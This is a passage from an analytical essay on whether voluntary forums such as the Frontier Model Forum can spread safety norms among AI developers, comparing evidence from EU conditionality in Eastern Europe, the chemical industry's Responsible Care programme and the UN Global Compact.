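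Johnston may still have been right about the diplomats of the 1990s. He wrote only about individuals and explicitly denied that "the state called China" had been persuaded. Those diplomats may have been sincere and later lost the argument, retired or moved to other posts. But he also expected the language of mutual security to constrain China more over time, by exposing any gap between its words and its conduct and making aggressive policies harder to propose. On this subject, at least, the language didn't constrain China much.

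The later events also cast doubt on Acharya's 2011 claim that the change in his Type III cases, including China, was irreversible, since China began building the islands in 2013.

Johnston later argued in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) that commentators had exaggerated how much China's diplomacy changed in 2010. In *China in a World of Orders* (2019), he argued that China supports some international arrangements and opposes others, so it makes little sense to ask whether it accepts "the" international order. Chinese officials may likewise have changed their minds about the forum's military observers and working meetings while nobody in authority changed their mind about the islands. But neither article examines what became of the forum team, so the most important question about the team remains open.

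### From the delegate to the company

When a company or a state sends people to a forum, the forum can directly change only those people's minds. Suppose that keeping a norm has a burden, C, of 10, and that neither membership nor reputation is at stake. The company then keeps the norm only if its conviction, P, exceeds 10. It sends two safety researchers to a forum, which raises their conviction from 2 to 12, while everyone else involved in the release stays at 2. If the researchers have a fifth of the influence over the decision, the company's P is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so it still breaks the norm even though the forum fully persuaded both delegates.

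If the researchers could veto the release, only their conviction would matter, and the company would keep the norm. The Frontier Model Forum asks applicants to have a review process. That process could turn a delegate's new belief into a decision, as long as the delegates, or people who listen to them, sit on the review.

Johnston expects delegates to be easiest to persuade when their superiors pay little attention, and the Chinese team had the most freedom while the forum was unimportant to Beijing. But superiors who pay little attention to a subject are unlikely to act on what their delegates learned. An AI company could solve this problem by sending its chief executive, but a chief executive has investors to think of and years of public statements to be consistent with, and is probably much harder to persuade.

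The Chinese diplomats made headway at home by commissioning research that supported their case, acquiring their own office, and using a phrase that the minister was willing to repeat. A safety researcher could similarly bring a forum's brief to a launch meeting and point out that other developers already run a test. Her colleagues may agree to the test because they don't want to look careless beside their competitors. That would be social influence, but persuading the delegate could still have started the process.

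Companies would have more reason to worry about the reports that left things out. A researcher might not tell her managers that the other members want a norm of delaying launches after a failed test, because she fears that the managers would leave the forum. The talks would continue, and the other members would believe that her company was coming to accept the norm. Her managers would learn about it only when a test failed and the other members expected them to wait. They might then feel, with some justification, that they had never agreed to anything.

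There is little public evidence about how much the people who attend AI forums influence releases. No published study seems to have followed an argument from a forum meeting to a launch decision. The evidence on safety staff in general is mixed. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable models, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was a senior and respected researcher, and by his own account he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for quite some time. That September, OpenAI said that a safety committee of its board would have the authority to delay a launch. This gave safety concerns a formal route to a decision, but safety staff would still have to convince the directors who held that authority.

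Johnston's method would work here if companies allowed it. A researcher could interview a developer's forum representatives before they first attend and again two years later. The researcher could also put the same questions to the managers who approve releases but have never attended, whose answers would matter more.

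## Persuasion compared with the promise of membership: European evidence

Johnston studied persuasion in one forum and had no comparison case. Eastern Europe in the 1990s provides one. International organisations there relied on persuasion for some issues and made membership conditional on a government's policy for others, often with the same governments.

Kelley (2004), in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*, made the most direct comparison of the two approaches, studying laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania from 1991 to 1999. About 700,000 residents of Latvia, most of them Russian speakers, had become stateless at independence, and Slovakia and Romania had large Hungarian minorities. The European Union, the Council of Europe and the OSCE wanted the four governments to treat these people more generously, which many local politicians opposed.

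### Sixty-four cases

Kelley divided the four countries' record into 64 cases, each covering one government's handling of one issue, such as citizenship for stateless children. She interviewed 76 people and read parliamentary debates, party documents and news reports. She then rated each resulting law as compatible, partly compatible or not compatible with international standards.

In 20 cases the organisations did not get involved. In 25 they used only persuasion and social influence, which Kelley did not try to separate. They visited ministers, wrote letters and published critical reports. In the other 19 they did all this and also said explicitly that admission to the Union or the Council depended on the change. The OSCE had no admission to offer, because all four countries already belonged to it.

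| What the organisations did | Compatible | Partly compatible | Not compatible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion and social influence only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Persuasion and social influence, with conditional admission | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

Almost three-quarters of the cases with conditionality ended in a fully compatible law. Of the cases with only persuasion and social influence, two (8%) did, which is no better than when the organisations did nothing. If partly compatible laws are included, governments moved towards the standards in 23 of the 44 cases where the organisations were involved, and in 4 of the 20 where they were not.

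Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were very polite to the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities but mocked his suggestions after he left. When he warned Slovakia about a draft election law, the foreign minister replied that parliament had already passed it.

The European organisations had been trying since 1992 to persuade Estonia's government to let stateless children become citizens. In July 1997 the European Commission raised the subject in its report on Estonia's readiness to join the Union. That December, days before European leaders chose which countries to negotiate with, the government agreed to discuss an amendment. The amendment failed twice in early 1998, then passed that December, a month after another critical report from the Commission. One member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to membership.

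An organisation that relies on promises made at admission risks members not keeping them. When the Council of Europe invited Romania to join in 1993, it urged Romania to pass a law on national minorities, in keeping with commitments the country had already made. Romania joined and made further promises but never passed the law, although some of its provisions later appeared in other laws. The Frontier Model Forum, which describes no check on its members after admission, runs a similar risk.

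### Domestic opposition

Kelley attributes these results to domestic opposition, meaning the parties and officials who would resist a law or lose by it. Persuasion may convince some politicians, but a law needs a majority. Conditionality can also win the votes of politicians who still dislike the law, if they want membership enough.

Kelley rated the opposition in each case. Her counts give the following results when partly compatible laws are included.

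| What the organisations did | Some improvement, strong opposition | Some improvement, weak or moderate opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 6 | 4 of 14 |
| Persuasion and social influence only | 3 of 15 | 4 of 10 |
| Persuasion and social influence, with conditional admission | 9 of 12 | 7 of 7 |

Against strong opposition, persuasion and social influence alone never produced a fully compatible law, while conditionality produced seven. But persuasion looks better in these figures than in the overall totals. The organisations tended to get involved where opposition was strong, so the cases where they tried persuasion were harder than the ones they left alone. Within each column of the table, persuasion did somewhat better than doing nothing, though the numbers are small.

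Kelley's ordered logit model supports the same conclusion. It gives each case a score, which rises with outside involvement and falls with opposition, and converts the score into probabilities. Persuasion and social influence add 2.4 to the score, and conditionality adds a further 3.7. Both effects are statistically significant when the model controls for opposition.

For an issue with strong opposition, the model estimates a 3% chance of a fully compatible law with persuasion and social influence alone, and 57% when conditionality is added. With weak opposition, the chance with persuasion and social influence alone is 74%. That is encouraging for a forum without incentives, but the model extrapolated the figure from other cases, because only one of the 64 combined weak opposition with persuasion alone.

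### Who wrote the reforms

Persuasion often shaped the content of reforms that governments made to gain membership. In June 1994, Latvia's parliament passed a citizenship law with strict quotas that would have kept many Russian speakers from ever becoming citizens. The Council of Europe said it could not admit Latvia with such a law. The following month, parliament replaced the quotas with a "window system" that the European organisations had helped to design.

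The Union usually told governments that they had to deal with an issue and left the wording to them. It relied on the OSCE and the Council to provide information and judge whether a law was good enough. During the final debate in Estonia, OSCE staff went to Tallinn to talk to undecided politicians, arguing that the amendment was right and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

An AI forum could end up in a similar position. If a government or a large customer began to require safety testing, developers would need to know what counted as an adequate test, and the forum might already have an answer that their engineers understood. Its discussions would then matter a lot, even if they had not persuaded anyone to accept a costly test beforehand.

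### Whether the comparison is fair

The organisations chose where to use conditionality, and they might have saved it for cases where they expected to succeed. Kelley's ratings show little sign of this. Opposition was strong in 12 of the 19 cases with conditionality and in 15 of the 25 with persuasion and social influence alone, about 60% of each. However, she rated opposition from the same case studies as the outcomes, and knowing that opposition won can easily make it seem stronger. Many of the cases also involve the same politicians and parliaments, so the 64 cases provide less information than 64 unrelated countries would.

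Persuasion may also have worked slowly. Kelley compared each government's decision with what the organisations did during the same period. If years of discussion had made a parliament more willing to change and the Union then mentioned membership, her method would attribute the whole change to the membership incentive. She replies that in several cases persuasion went on for years without effect until the organisations made membership conditional on change. But this could have happened either because persuasion failed or because it gradually made governments more willing to accept the conditions.

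Some votes support Kelley's reading. Slovakia's parliament twice passed changes to the penal code that would have let courts jail people for organising "subversive" rallies, and the president returned them both times. On the third attempt, in February 1997, some members of the governing coalition defected and the changes failed. The previous vote had been only a few months earlier, there had been little persuasion in between, and the text had become milder. Meanwhile, the Union was preparing its assessment of Slovakia's application.

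Even so, we can't tell from the 64 cases what the promise of membership would have achieved by itself, because the organisations never used conditionality without persuasion. Kelley thinks it plausible that most of the same results would have come about eventually.

Kelley's measure also leaves out anything that didn't become law. If an official came to think the citizenship rules unjust but lost the vote, that counts as a failure of persuasion. A law counts as a success even if a government passed it to satisfy the Union and then applied it badly, and Kelley reports that the Baltic states still had problems implementing naturalisation. None of the governments had reversed its changes by 2004, but this is weak evidence that they had internalised the norms, because they still had reasons not to annoy the Union.

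The hardest question for AI is whether persuasion would work as badly where nobody offered a reward. All four governments wanted to join the Union. A government that expects a reward for a concession has a reason not to make it without one, and politicians who see membership tied to some requests may conclude that the others are optional. Persuasion could therefore work less well alongside a reward than alone. But the prospect of membership could also have made persuasion more effective. Kelley counted a case as conditional only if an organisation made the link explicit, so some governments in the persuasion group may have conceded because they guessed that the Union was watching.

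### When the price is power

Schimmelfennig (2005) goes further than Kelley, arguing in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* that conditional admission to the EU or NATO was necessary for sustained compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had initially violated liberal norms. He describes socialisation as a process of reinforcement, in which a government complies for as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so. Under the definition used here, this would be compliance without socialisation, because it depends on the rewards.

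He also argues that conditionality worked where a country's main parties were all liberal, or where liberal and antiliberal parties competed, but failed under antiliberal regimes. One explanation is that a ruler who stays in power by breaking democratic norms would risk losing power by following them, and membership is rarely worth that risk.

Kelley's cases partly fit this pattern. Seventeen of them arose under Slovakia's Vladimír Mečiar or Romania's Ion Iliescu, whom she classes as authoritarian leaders, and 12 of these ended in incompatible laws. Mečiar insisted on changing the election laws even though this put membership at risk. But the penal code failed while he was prime minister, so conditionality could sometimes succeed even under such a leader. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because Schimmelfennig's detailed cases are Slovakia and Latvia, which Kelley also studied.

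The prospect of membership could also explain results that seem to show successful persuasion. Alexandra Gheciu and Trine Flockhart reported that NATO had taught democratic norms to officials and politicians from Eastern Europe. Freyburg (2012), in *Planting the Seeds of Change Inside*, points out that these people came from candidate countries and that NATO taught them while membership was in prospect. They may have been persuaded, but the prospect of membership also gave them a good reason to appear persuaded.

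### Moroccan officials who worked with Europeans

Morocco had no prospect of joining the European Union, but its ministries took part in the Union's Twinning programme. European civil servants moved into a ministry for up to two years and worked with local staff on practical problems, such as competition policy. They brought rules written for democracies, including rules on consulting the public and releasing information, though teaching democracy was not their main purpose.

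Freyburg (2014), in *Transgovernmental Networks as an Apprenticeship in Democracy*, surveyed 150 Moroccan officials in the summer of 2008, of whom 83 had taken part in Twinning. Most of the others worked in comparable departments without a Twinning project. About 96% of the officials she approached responded. Respondents rated their agreement with eight statements describing democratic administration (for instance, that a civil servant should give information to anyone who asks for it) and three describing authoritarian practice.

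Participants scored 1.69 points higher on the democratic statements, on a scale from 8 to 40, after adjustment for age, education, position and other differences. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but small, at about a fifth of a point per statement on a five-point scale. Across all eleven statements, the difference was 1.31 points on a scale from 11 to 55, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Participants were not significantly more likely to reject the authoritarian statements, though those three items formed an unreliable scale.

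Officials who had studied in a democracy or followed foreign media did not differ significantly from their colleagues. Freyburg concludes that people learn such norms by practising them with others, and that general exposure isn't enough. An engineer might likewise learn more from running a safety test with a rival company's staff than from reading that company's report on the test.

Self-selection is a smaller problem here than in many studies, because whole departments joined the programme rather than individual officials. But Freyburg surveyed everyone only once, after the projects had begun, so we can't be sure that participants' views had changed. Both groups agreed strongly with the democratic statements, averaging more than 4 out of 5 on each. Participants may also have learned what Europeans like to hear. Freyburg accepts this and counts it as a form of socialisation, so her survey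 can't separate persuasion from role playing.

She did not measure whether anyone behaved differently at work or whether any policy changed. She notes that officials who acted on democratic views might be moved to worse jobs or dismissed. One European project leader told her that the Moroccans regretted that they couldn't work the same way outside the programme. If he was right, they had learned a better way of working but had no authority to use it. Her 2012 article draws on the same survey, so it isn't a second test.

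### The OSCE in Central Asia

The OSCE admitted the Central Asian states even though they did not meet its standards on democracy and human rights. *The OSCE in Central Asia* (2022) describes this as a consistent choice of socialisation over conditionality, made on the assumption that membership would help improve a state's record.

The results were poor. Simão, in *The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly and the Promotion of Democratic Governance*, writes that the region's governments kept their autocratic systems and were little affected by Western efforts to democratise them. She attributes the Assembly's limited success partly to international parliamentary bodies having little influence on governments. Warkotsch (2007), in *The OSCE as an agent of socialisation*, compares an explanation based on the gains and losses from complying with one based on the legitimacy of the norms and the prior attitudes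 of their intended audience. He considers the prospects for change bleak under either explanation.

It is less clear that the OSCE gave persuasion a proper trial. The International Crisis Group reported that other members had shown little interest in the region until September 2001, and that host governments often viewed the organisation with suspicion. Lewis (2012), in *Who's Socialising Whom*, adds that the OSCE played down some contested issues to reduce conflict, while the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, to which China and Russia belong, promoted competing norms. If a forum avoids its most contested norms to keep its members comfortable, their failure to adopt those norms shows little about whether persuasion works.

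None of these works provides an effect size to compare with Kelley's. Merlingen and Ostrauskaite also dispute the general assumption that only organisations with large funds or military forces can socialise states, and argue that the OSCE and the Council of Europe played an important part. Influence on what officials say and how they draft laws would be consistent with both their view and Kelley's results, but it would not show that persuasion could overcome the resistance of a government that expected to lose by changing.

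### Opposition inside an AI company

In an AI company, the equivalent of domestic opposition would be the people who lose if the company keeps a safety norm. For a norm of delaying launches after a failed test, these might include sales staff with targets, researchers who want the computing power for their next project, and executives who have promised investors a release date. Few of them would object much to publishing test results. If companies resemble the governments Kelley studied, publication would therefore spread much more easily than delay through a forum without incentives. Rivalry between companies also makes delay harder to spread than publication.

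Before a forum tried to spread a norm, an outsider could estimate this opposition by asking who would lose money or influence and whether they could block the decision. The outsider should count personal interests separately from the company's. Kelley notes that some leaders benefited from the existing rules even where their country would have gained from joining. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launches may be in the same position.

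Who takes part in the decision may also matter. Six of the eight cases with ethnic minority parties in government produced a fully compatible law, compared with 12 of the other 56. A possible parallel is for AI developers to give safety staff a vote on releases. But the difference was no longer significant once Kelley allowed for other factors, and Western influence was partly responsible for bringing those parties into government.

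A company is easier to change than a parliament in that its chief executive can often overrule the sales department. Estonia's prime minister led a minority government with 37 seats, and his coalition could not risk offending nationalists even though it was open to some reform. But if the chief executive is the main opponent of the norm, the safety staff cannot wait for an election to bring in someone else.

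Conditionality also gave politicians an excuse. Some Estonian members of parliament said in speeches that they were voting for the amendment because of international pressure. A manager who delays a launch to follow a voluntary norm doesn't have that excuse and has to tell her colleagues it was her own decision.

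## Voluntary industry programmes without sanctions

Kelley studied governments, and companies might respond differently to a voluntary norm. The best-studied industrial example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association set up in 1989. In its early years it relied on meetings, advice and peer pressure, much as an AI safety forum does. American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could compare members with companies that never joined.

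### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies with excellent records. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

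The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, promised to follow ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, the care of products after sale, and relations with neighbours. The association wanted to win back public trust. It also hoped to avoid costly government intervention, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

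The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no results that a company had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Many frontier safety frameworks similarly describe a process and let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies at first had no deadline for carrying out the codes. Only a consultant who added up the results knew how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the association set the end of 1999 as the deadline and started giving the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board. From 1994 companies could also ask for an outside review of their management systems, but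 by July 2000 only about half had done so.

The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one. A board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. Trade associations also depend on their members' fees, and a company under too much pressure can leave. Nash writes that some reportedly did.

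The association gave its members advice and lobbied for them, so V in the earlier accounting was above zero. Responsible Care formally made membership conditional on following the codes, but a member that neglected them had almost no chance of losing the association's benefits. So q was close to zero, and therefore the membership incentive, M, was too.

The programme had no sanctions, but it had most of the other tools a forum can use. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could advise lagging ones and executives could embarrass one another. King and Lenox thought the programme might work through informal pressure, new values and the transfer of good practices, which correspond roughly to social influence, persuasion and copying. They also thought it might fail because companies with poor records would join to hide them (adverse selection), or because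 members would make less effort once the programme's reputation protected them.

### Comparing each plant with similar ones

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which chemical plants above a certain size have reported their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

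King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on federal rules for accidental spills, which require a company to take emergency action after spilling one pound of the most toxic chemicals or 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic.

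They also needed a fair way to compare large plants with small ones, and makers of synthetic fibres with makers of industrial gases. For each sector and year, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

and put the result on a standard scale. Suppose plants with 200 employees in one sector normally emit 1,000 weighted pounds. A plant of that size that emits 1,300 gets a positive score, and one that emits 700 gets a negative score. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. Its relative improvement was the fall in this score over a year, so a company improved only if it gained on its peers.

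### The companies that joined

In 1990, members of Responsible Care were larger than other companies, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also operated in dirtier sectors, and their plants emitted more than other plants of the same size in the same sector.

Emitting more than similar plants is a better sign of adverse selection than operating in a dirty sector, because it suggests that a company manages its pollution worse than its peers do. Operating in a dirty sector doesn't show this, since a company can make a hazardous product as carefully as anyone could.

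Even so, most of the 1990 members already belonged to the association when it adopted Responsible Care, and had presumably joined for its other benefits. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that 89% of participating plants belonged to companies that had been in the association in 1988 and 1989. These companies could have resigned, but staying in a trade association is different from joining a programme to hide behind it.

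The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of adverse selection, because they knew that membership included Responsible Care. King and Lenox found that these companies also had higher emissions than comparable companies that stayed out, though the difference was smaller than for the original members. The companies that left had higher emissions than non-members too, so there is no evidence that clean members were leaving as dirty ones arrived, which would have made the adverse selection steadily worse.

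### How fast members improved

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's scale, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of yearly changes. King and Lenox controlled for each company's size, sector and starting emissions, so these differences don't explain the gap.

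This comparison doesn't prove that joining made companies slacken. Some may have joined because they found pollution unusually hard to reduce, and would have improved slowly anyway. King and Lenox therefore also ran a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left. If membership encourages slackening, a company's improvement should slow after it joins. The estimate suggested a slowdown but was not statistically significant, and few companies had joined or left during the period, so the test had little data. King and Lenox are more confident that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it.

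King and Lenox also looked at total emissions from 1987 onwards. Before 1990, members of the association reduced their emissions about as fast as other companies. After 1990, other companies' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

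If that is right, the programme helped non-members improve, and a comparison of members with non-members would count that improvement against it. But many other things changed around 1990, including federal law on air pollution, so non-members may have improved for reasons unrelated to the programme.

### Correcting for self-selection

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's results could be misleading in either direction. They also distrusted the plants' yearly output figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate past employment, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

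Their own study covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. To correct for self-selection, they looked for what economists call instruments, factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of pressure from local regulators. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has already done some of what the programme requires. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes part of the programme, although New Jersey regulators have no power over it. Any resulting change in the Louisiana plant's emissions should then come from the programme.

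This method only works for companies with several plants. The analysis of the full sample used three other instruments: whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, whether it had taken part in the programme the previous year, and how many other plants in its sector took part.

| Estimate | Members' toxicity-weighted pollution compared with similar non-members' |
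|---|---|
| Working paper, no correction for self-selection | About 24% higher per employee |
| Working paper, corrected, all plants | 5% higher per employee, not statistically significant |
| Working paper, corrected, companies with several plants | 3% higher per employee, not statistically significant |
| Working paper, corrected, separate estimates for different periods | 7 to 9% higher per employee in some periods |
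| Published article (2013) | 15.9% higher in total, 15.1% higher relative to plant size |

Before the correction, members' plants released about 24% more air pollution per employee than non-members' plants with similar characteristics and similar pollution the year before. The correction reduced the gap to 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from which companies joined, and at most a small part from members slackening afterwards. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that companies that found it hard to reduce pollution joined to look green.

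The estimates of 7 to 9% come from versions that allowed the effect to vary over time. The effect was 9% in 1990–92 and in 1999–2001, but only 5% and 2% in the two periods between. Even the 9% estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually apply.

The published article's estimates are roughly twice as high as the working paper's. It used a larger sample, of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies, and reported estimates for both total pollution and pollution relative to plant size. These are almost the same, so the choice of measure can't explain much of the difference. A change in the instruments might explain more, because the published summary no longer lists a company's participation the year before as an instrument. That instrument was questionable, since whatever led a company to join last year probably still affects it this year. The working paper's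 estimate also depended on how it allowed for lasting differences between plants. One alternative method gave an estimate of 11%, though this wasn't significant either.

Neither version of the paper found that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution on average, and it is unclear whether the programme increased it. In the working paper, the most favourable end of the 95% confidence interval is a reduction of only 2%.

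The instruments may also be invalid. Dow might respond to trouble in New Jersey by adopting a cleaner process at all its plants, which would reduce emissions in Louisiana whether or not Dow joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of such problems in their statistical checks, but they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

Neither King and Lenox nor Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could tell why managers acted as they did. A company that joined to deflect criticism might report the same emissions as one that believed in the codes but couldn't afford new equipment. Howard and colleagues, whose work Nash describes, studied 16 medium-sized members in 1995 and got closer to managers' reasons. Some companies said the programme had made little difference, and others used it mainly for publicity. But some had used it to improve their practices, and a few called it a "whole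 new way of thinking". An average effect close to zero could hide all of these responses.

### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, counting accidents that killed someone or hospitalised at least three people. They estimate that taking part in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

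This is encouraging, since an accident led to Responsible Care, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimate that the programme prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants among those linked to chemical processes or to violations of its codes. These accidents are a subset of the total, so the programme can't have prevented more of them than it prevented overall, unless it caused accidents of other kinds. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant.

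A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a more plausible reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants each year. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants each year, so by this estimate they would have had about 2.25 without the programme. A reduction of 29% would still be well worth having, but this estimate is also uncertain because matching can't correct for differences that the researchers did not observe.

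Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to the costs and benefits of each improvement for the company. Accidents are expensive, and managers can often prevent them by being more attentive. Preventing them may save a company money on insurance and legal claims, and its workers have an interest in helping. Reducing emissions often requires new equipment, and because the law did not regulate many of the chemicals, a company might gain little from the expense. In the earlier accounting, C was low for preventing accidents and high for reducing pollution.

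Responsible Care could help with accidents by getting chief executives to pay attention. They had to sign their companies' reports, and at regional meetings they faced questions from executives of leading companies. An AI forum might likewise get a chief executive to notice that the company's models are easy to steal, but it would probably have more trouble getting them to delay a profitable release.

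Members also became stricter with the companies that handled their products. All 16 companies in the 1995 study checked the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that did not meet their standards. The distributors' trade association then wrote its own code, and by the end of the decade it had expelled a dozen companies that refused its checks. The chemical companies could put pressure on distributors, which needed their business, in a way they could not on one another.

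### A programme designed for learning

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and later added corruption to these topics. A company joined by sending a letter of support from its chief executive. It then had to publish a yearly progress report, which the Compact did not verify.

John Ruggie, who was largely responsible for the idea of the Compact, described its core as a "learning forum" where companies would discuss examples of what they had done. He hoped good practices would drive out bad ones. Georg Kell, the Compact's director, said it kept its entry requirements low on purpose, so that companies with serious problems could join and improve. This is close to Johnston's argument for admitting sceptics to a forum early.

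Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, compared members and non-members of the United Nations Global Compact among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members performed worse than non-members on human rights and environmental measures that were fundamental and costly to change. They improved only on more superficial measures. To allow for self-selection, Berliner and Prakash compared changes over time, matched similar companies and used instrumental variables. *The United Nations global compact* is less critical, concluding that the Compact had not yet been shown to bring about across-the-board improvements that members would not have made anyway.

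Common Dreams (2011) reports that the Compact had expelled more than 2,000 companies, yet UN inspectors concluded that it lacked adequate entry criteria and effective monitoring. Berliner and Prakash explain that it removed companies only for failing to submit reports, and at first only after four years. A company that treated its workers badly but reported on time could stay. The probability of expulsion, q, was therefore substantial for a company that didn't report and close to zero for one that reported but ignored the principles. An AI forum could also expel members for missing paperwork without enforcing any safety norm.

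### Programmes that worked better

Berliner and Prakash's short review of voluntary environmental programmes is less discouraging. Of the eight evaluations it compares, four found some improvement and four found little or none.

Three of the four favourable evaluations concern ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that relies on outside auditors. US plants that adopted it, for example, complied better with the Clean Air Act. But two other evaluations of ISO 14001 found no improvement, so audits don't guarantee results. Members of Responsible Care began to pollute less than non-members after the programme introduced outside certification.

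The fourth favourable evaluation concerns 33/50, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Khanna and Damon found that participants reduced their emissions more than non-participants. The programme had no penalties, but it did have numerical targets, and the agency that ran it also wrote regulations. Responsible Care had no such targets, and the industry ran it.

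Even this success is disputed. Gamper-Rabindran's earlier study of 33/50 in the chemical and metal industries found no such benefit, and in a working paper she and Finger liken those results to the increases in some of their estimates for Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a debate between researchers who find voluntary programmes effective and others who are just as sure that they are useless or even harmful. The researchers disagree partly about how to correct for self-selection, which can change the answer considerably, as the table above shows.

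The evidence on voluntary programmes is more discouraging when members assess themselves, choose their own targets and face no consequences for doing badly. The existing AI forums mostly resemble such programmes, though the evidence doesn't show that voluntary programmes always fail.

### Why AI developers are harder to measure

King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is probably one of them. Developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves and change them from one model to the next. No law requires every developer to report a common measure of its safety conduct each year, whereas covered facilities must report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory annually.

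There is no agreed way to weight the dangers of AI either. Federal rules gave King and Lenox a way to compare arsenic with rubbing alcohol, but it is much harder to say how many minor jailbreaks are as bad as one model that can help design a virus. The worst AI accidents may also be so rare that a careless developer could go for years without one.

Even with perfect data, there would be too few AI companies for this kind of statistical comparison. King and Lenox compared well over 100 members with more than 1,000 non-members. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and only a handful of outside companies build comparable models, so one unusual company could change the result.

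These differences make the chemical evidence more worrying for AI in one respect. King and Lenox point out that poor performers can hide behind a programme only if outsiders can't see their performance. Chemical companies had to report their emissions publicly, and Responsible Care still didn't make its members improve faster than other companies. An AI developer can more easily keep a skipped test secret, so it should be more tempted to join a forum to hide poor performance.

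On the other hand, a poor performer would be easier to notice among six famous companies than among 160 chemical manufacturers. Safety staff at the other five would probably hear about a member that habitually skipped its tests, if only from employees who changed jobs. The accident results are also somewhat encouraging for an AI forum, especially for norms that protect the developer as well as the public. But they mostly concern ordinary industrial accidents, which hurt a company's own workers and happen often enough for managers to learn from them.

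It is also too early to say whether AI forums attract poor performers. The Frontier Model Forum's members make some of the most powerful and therefore most dangerous models, but this is like operating in a polluting industry, which doesn't make a firm a poor performer within it. Adverse selection would mean that members handle those models less carefully than other developers would. Their high scores on the White House commitments suggest that they don't, but those scores measured what companies disclosed.

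The forum could collect better evidence without waiting for a law. For each major release, members could record which planned safety tests they finished before launch and which they postponed or dropped. An outside researcher could check whether members finished more of their planned tests after the forum adopted a norm on testing. Self-reported data from only six companies would give a rough answer, but it would be better than the evidence available now.

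## Competition between developers and the cost of keeping a norm

When a developer keeps a costly norm, its competitors can benefit in two ways. They share in the public trust its caution earns, without contributing to it. They can also take its customers by launching their own models while it is still testing. A forum may be able to do a lot about the lost customers, but much less about the shared trust.

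### Free riding on the industry's reputation

Lenox treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery that anyone can use. An accident at one company can hurt the others, as it did after Bhopal, when investors marked down other chemical companies as well as Union Carbide. By the same logic, a company that prevents an accident also helps rivals that have spent nothing on safety.

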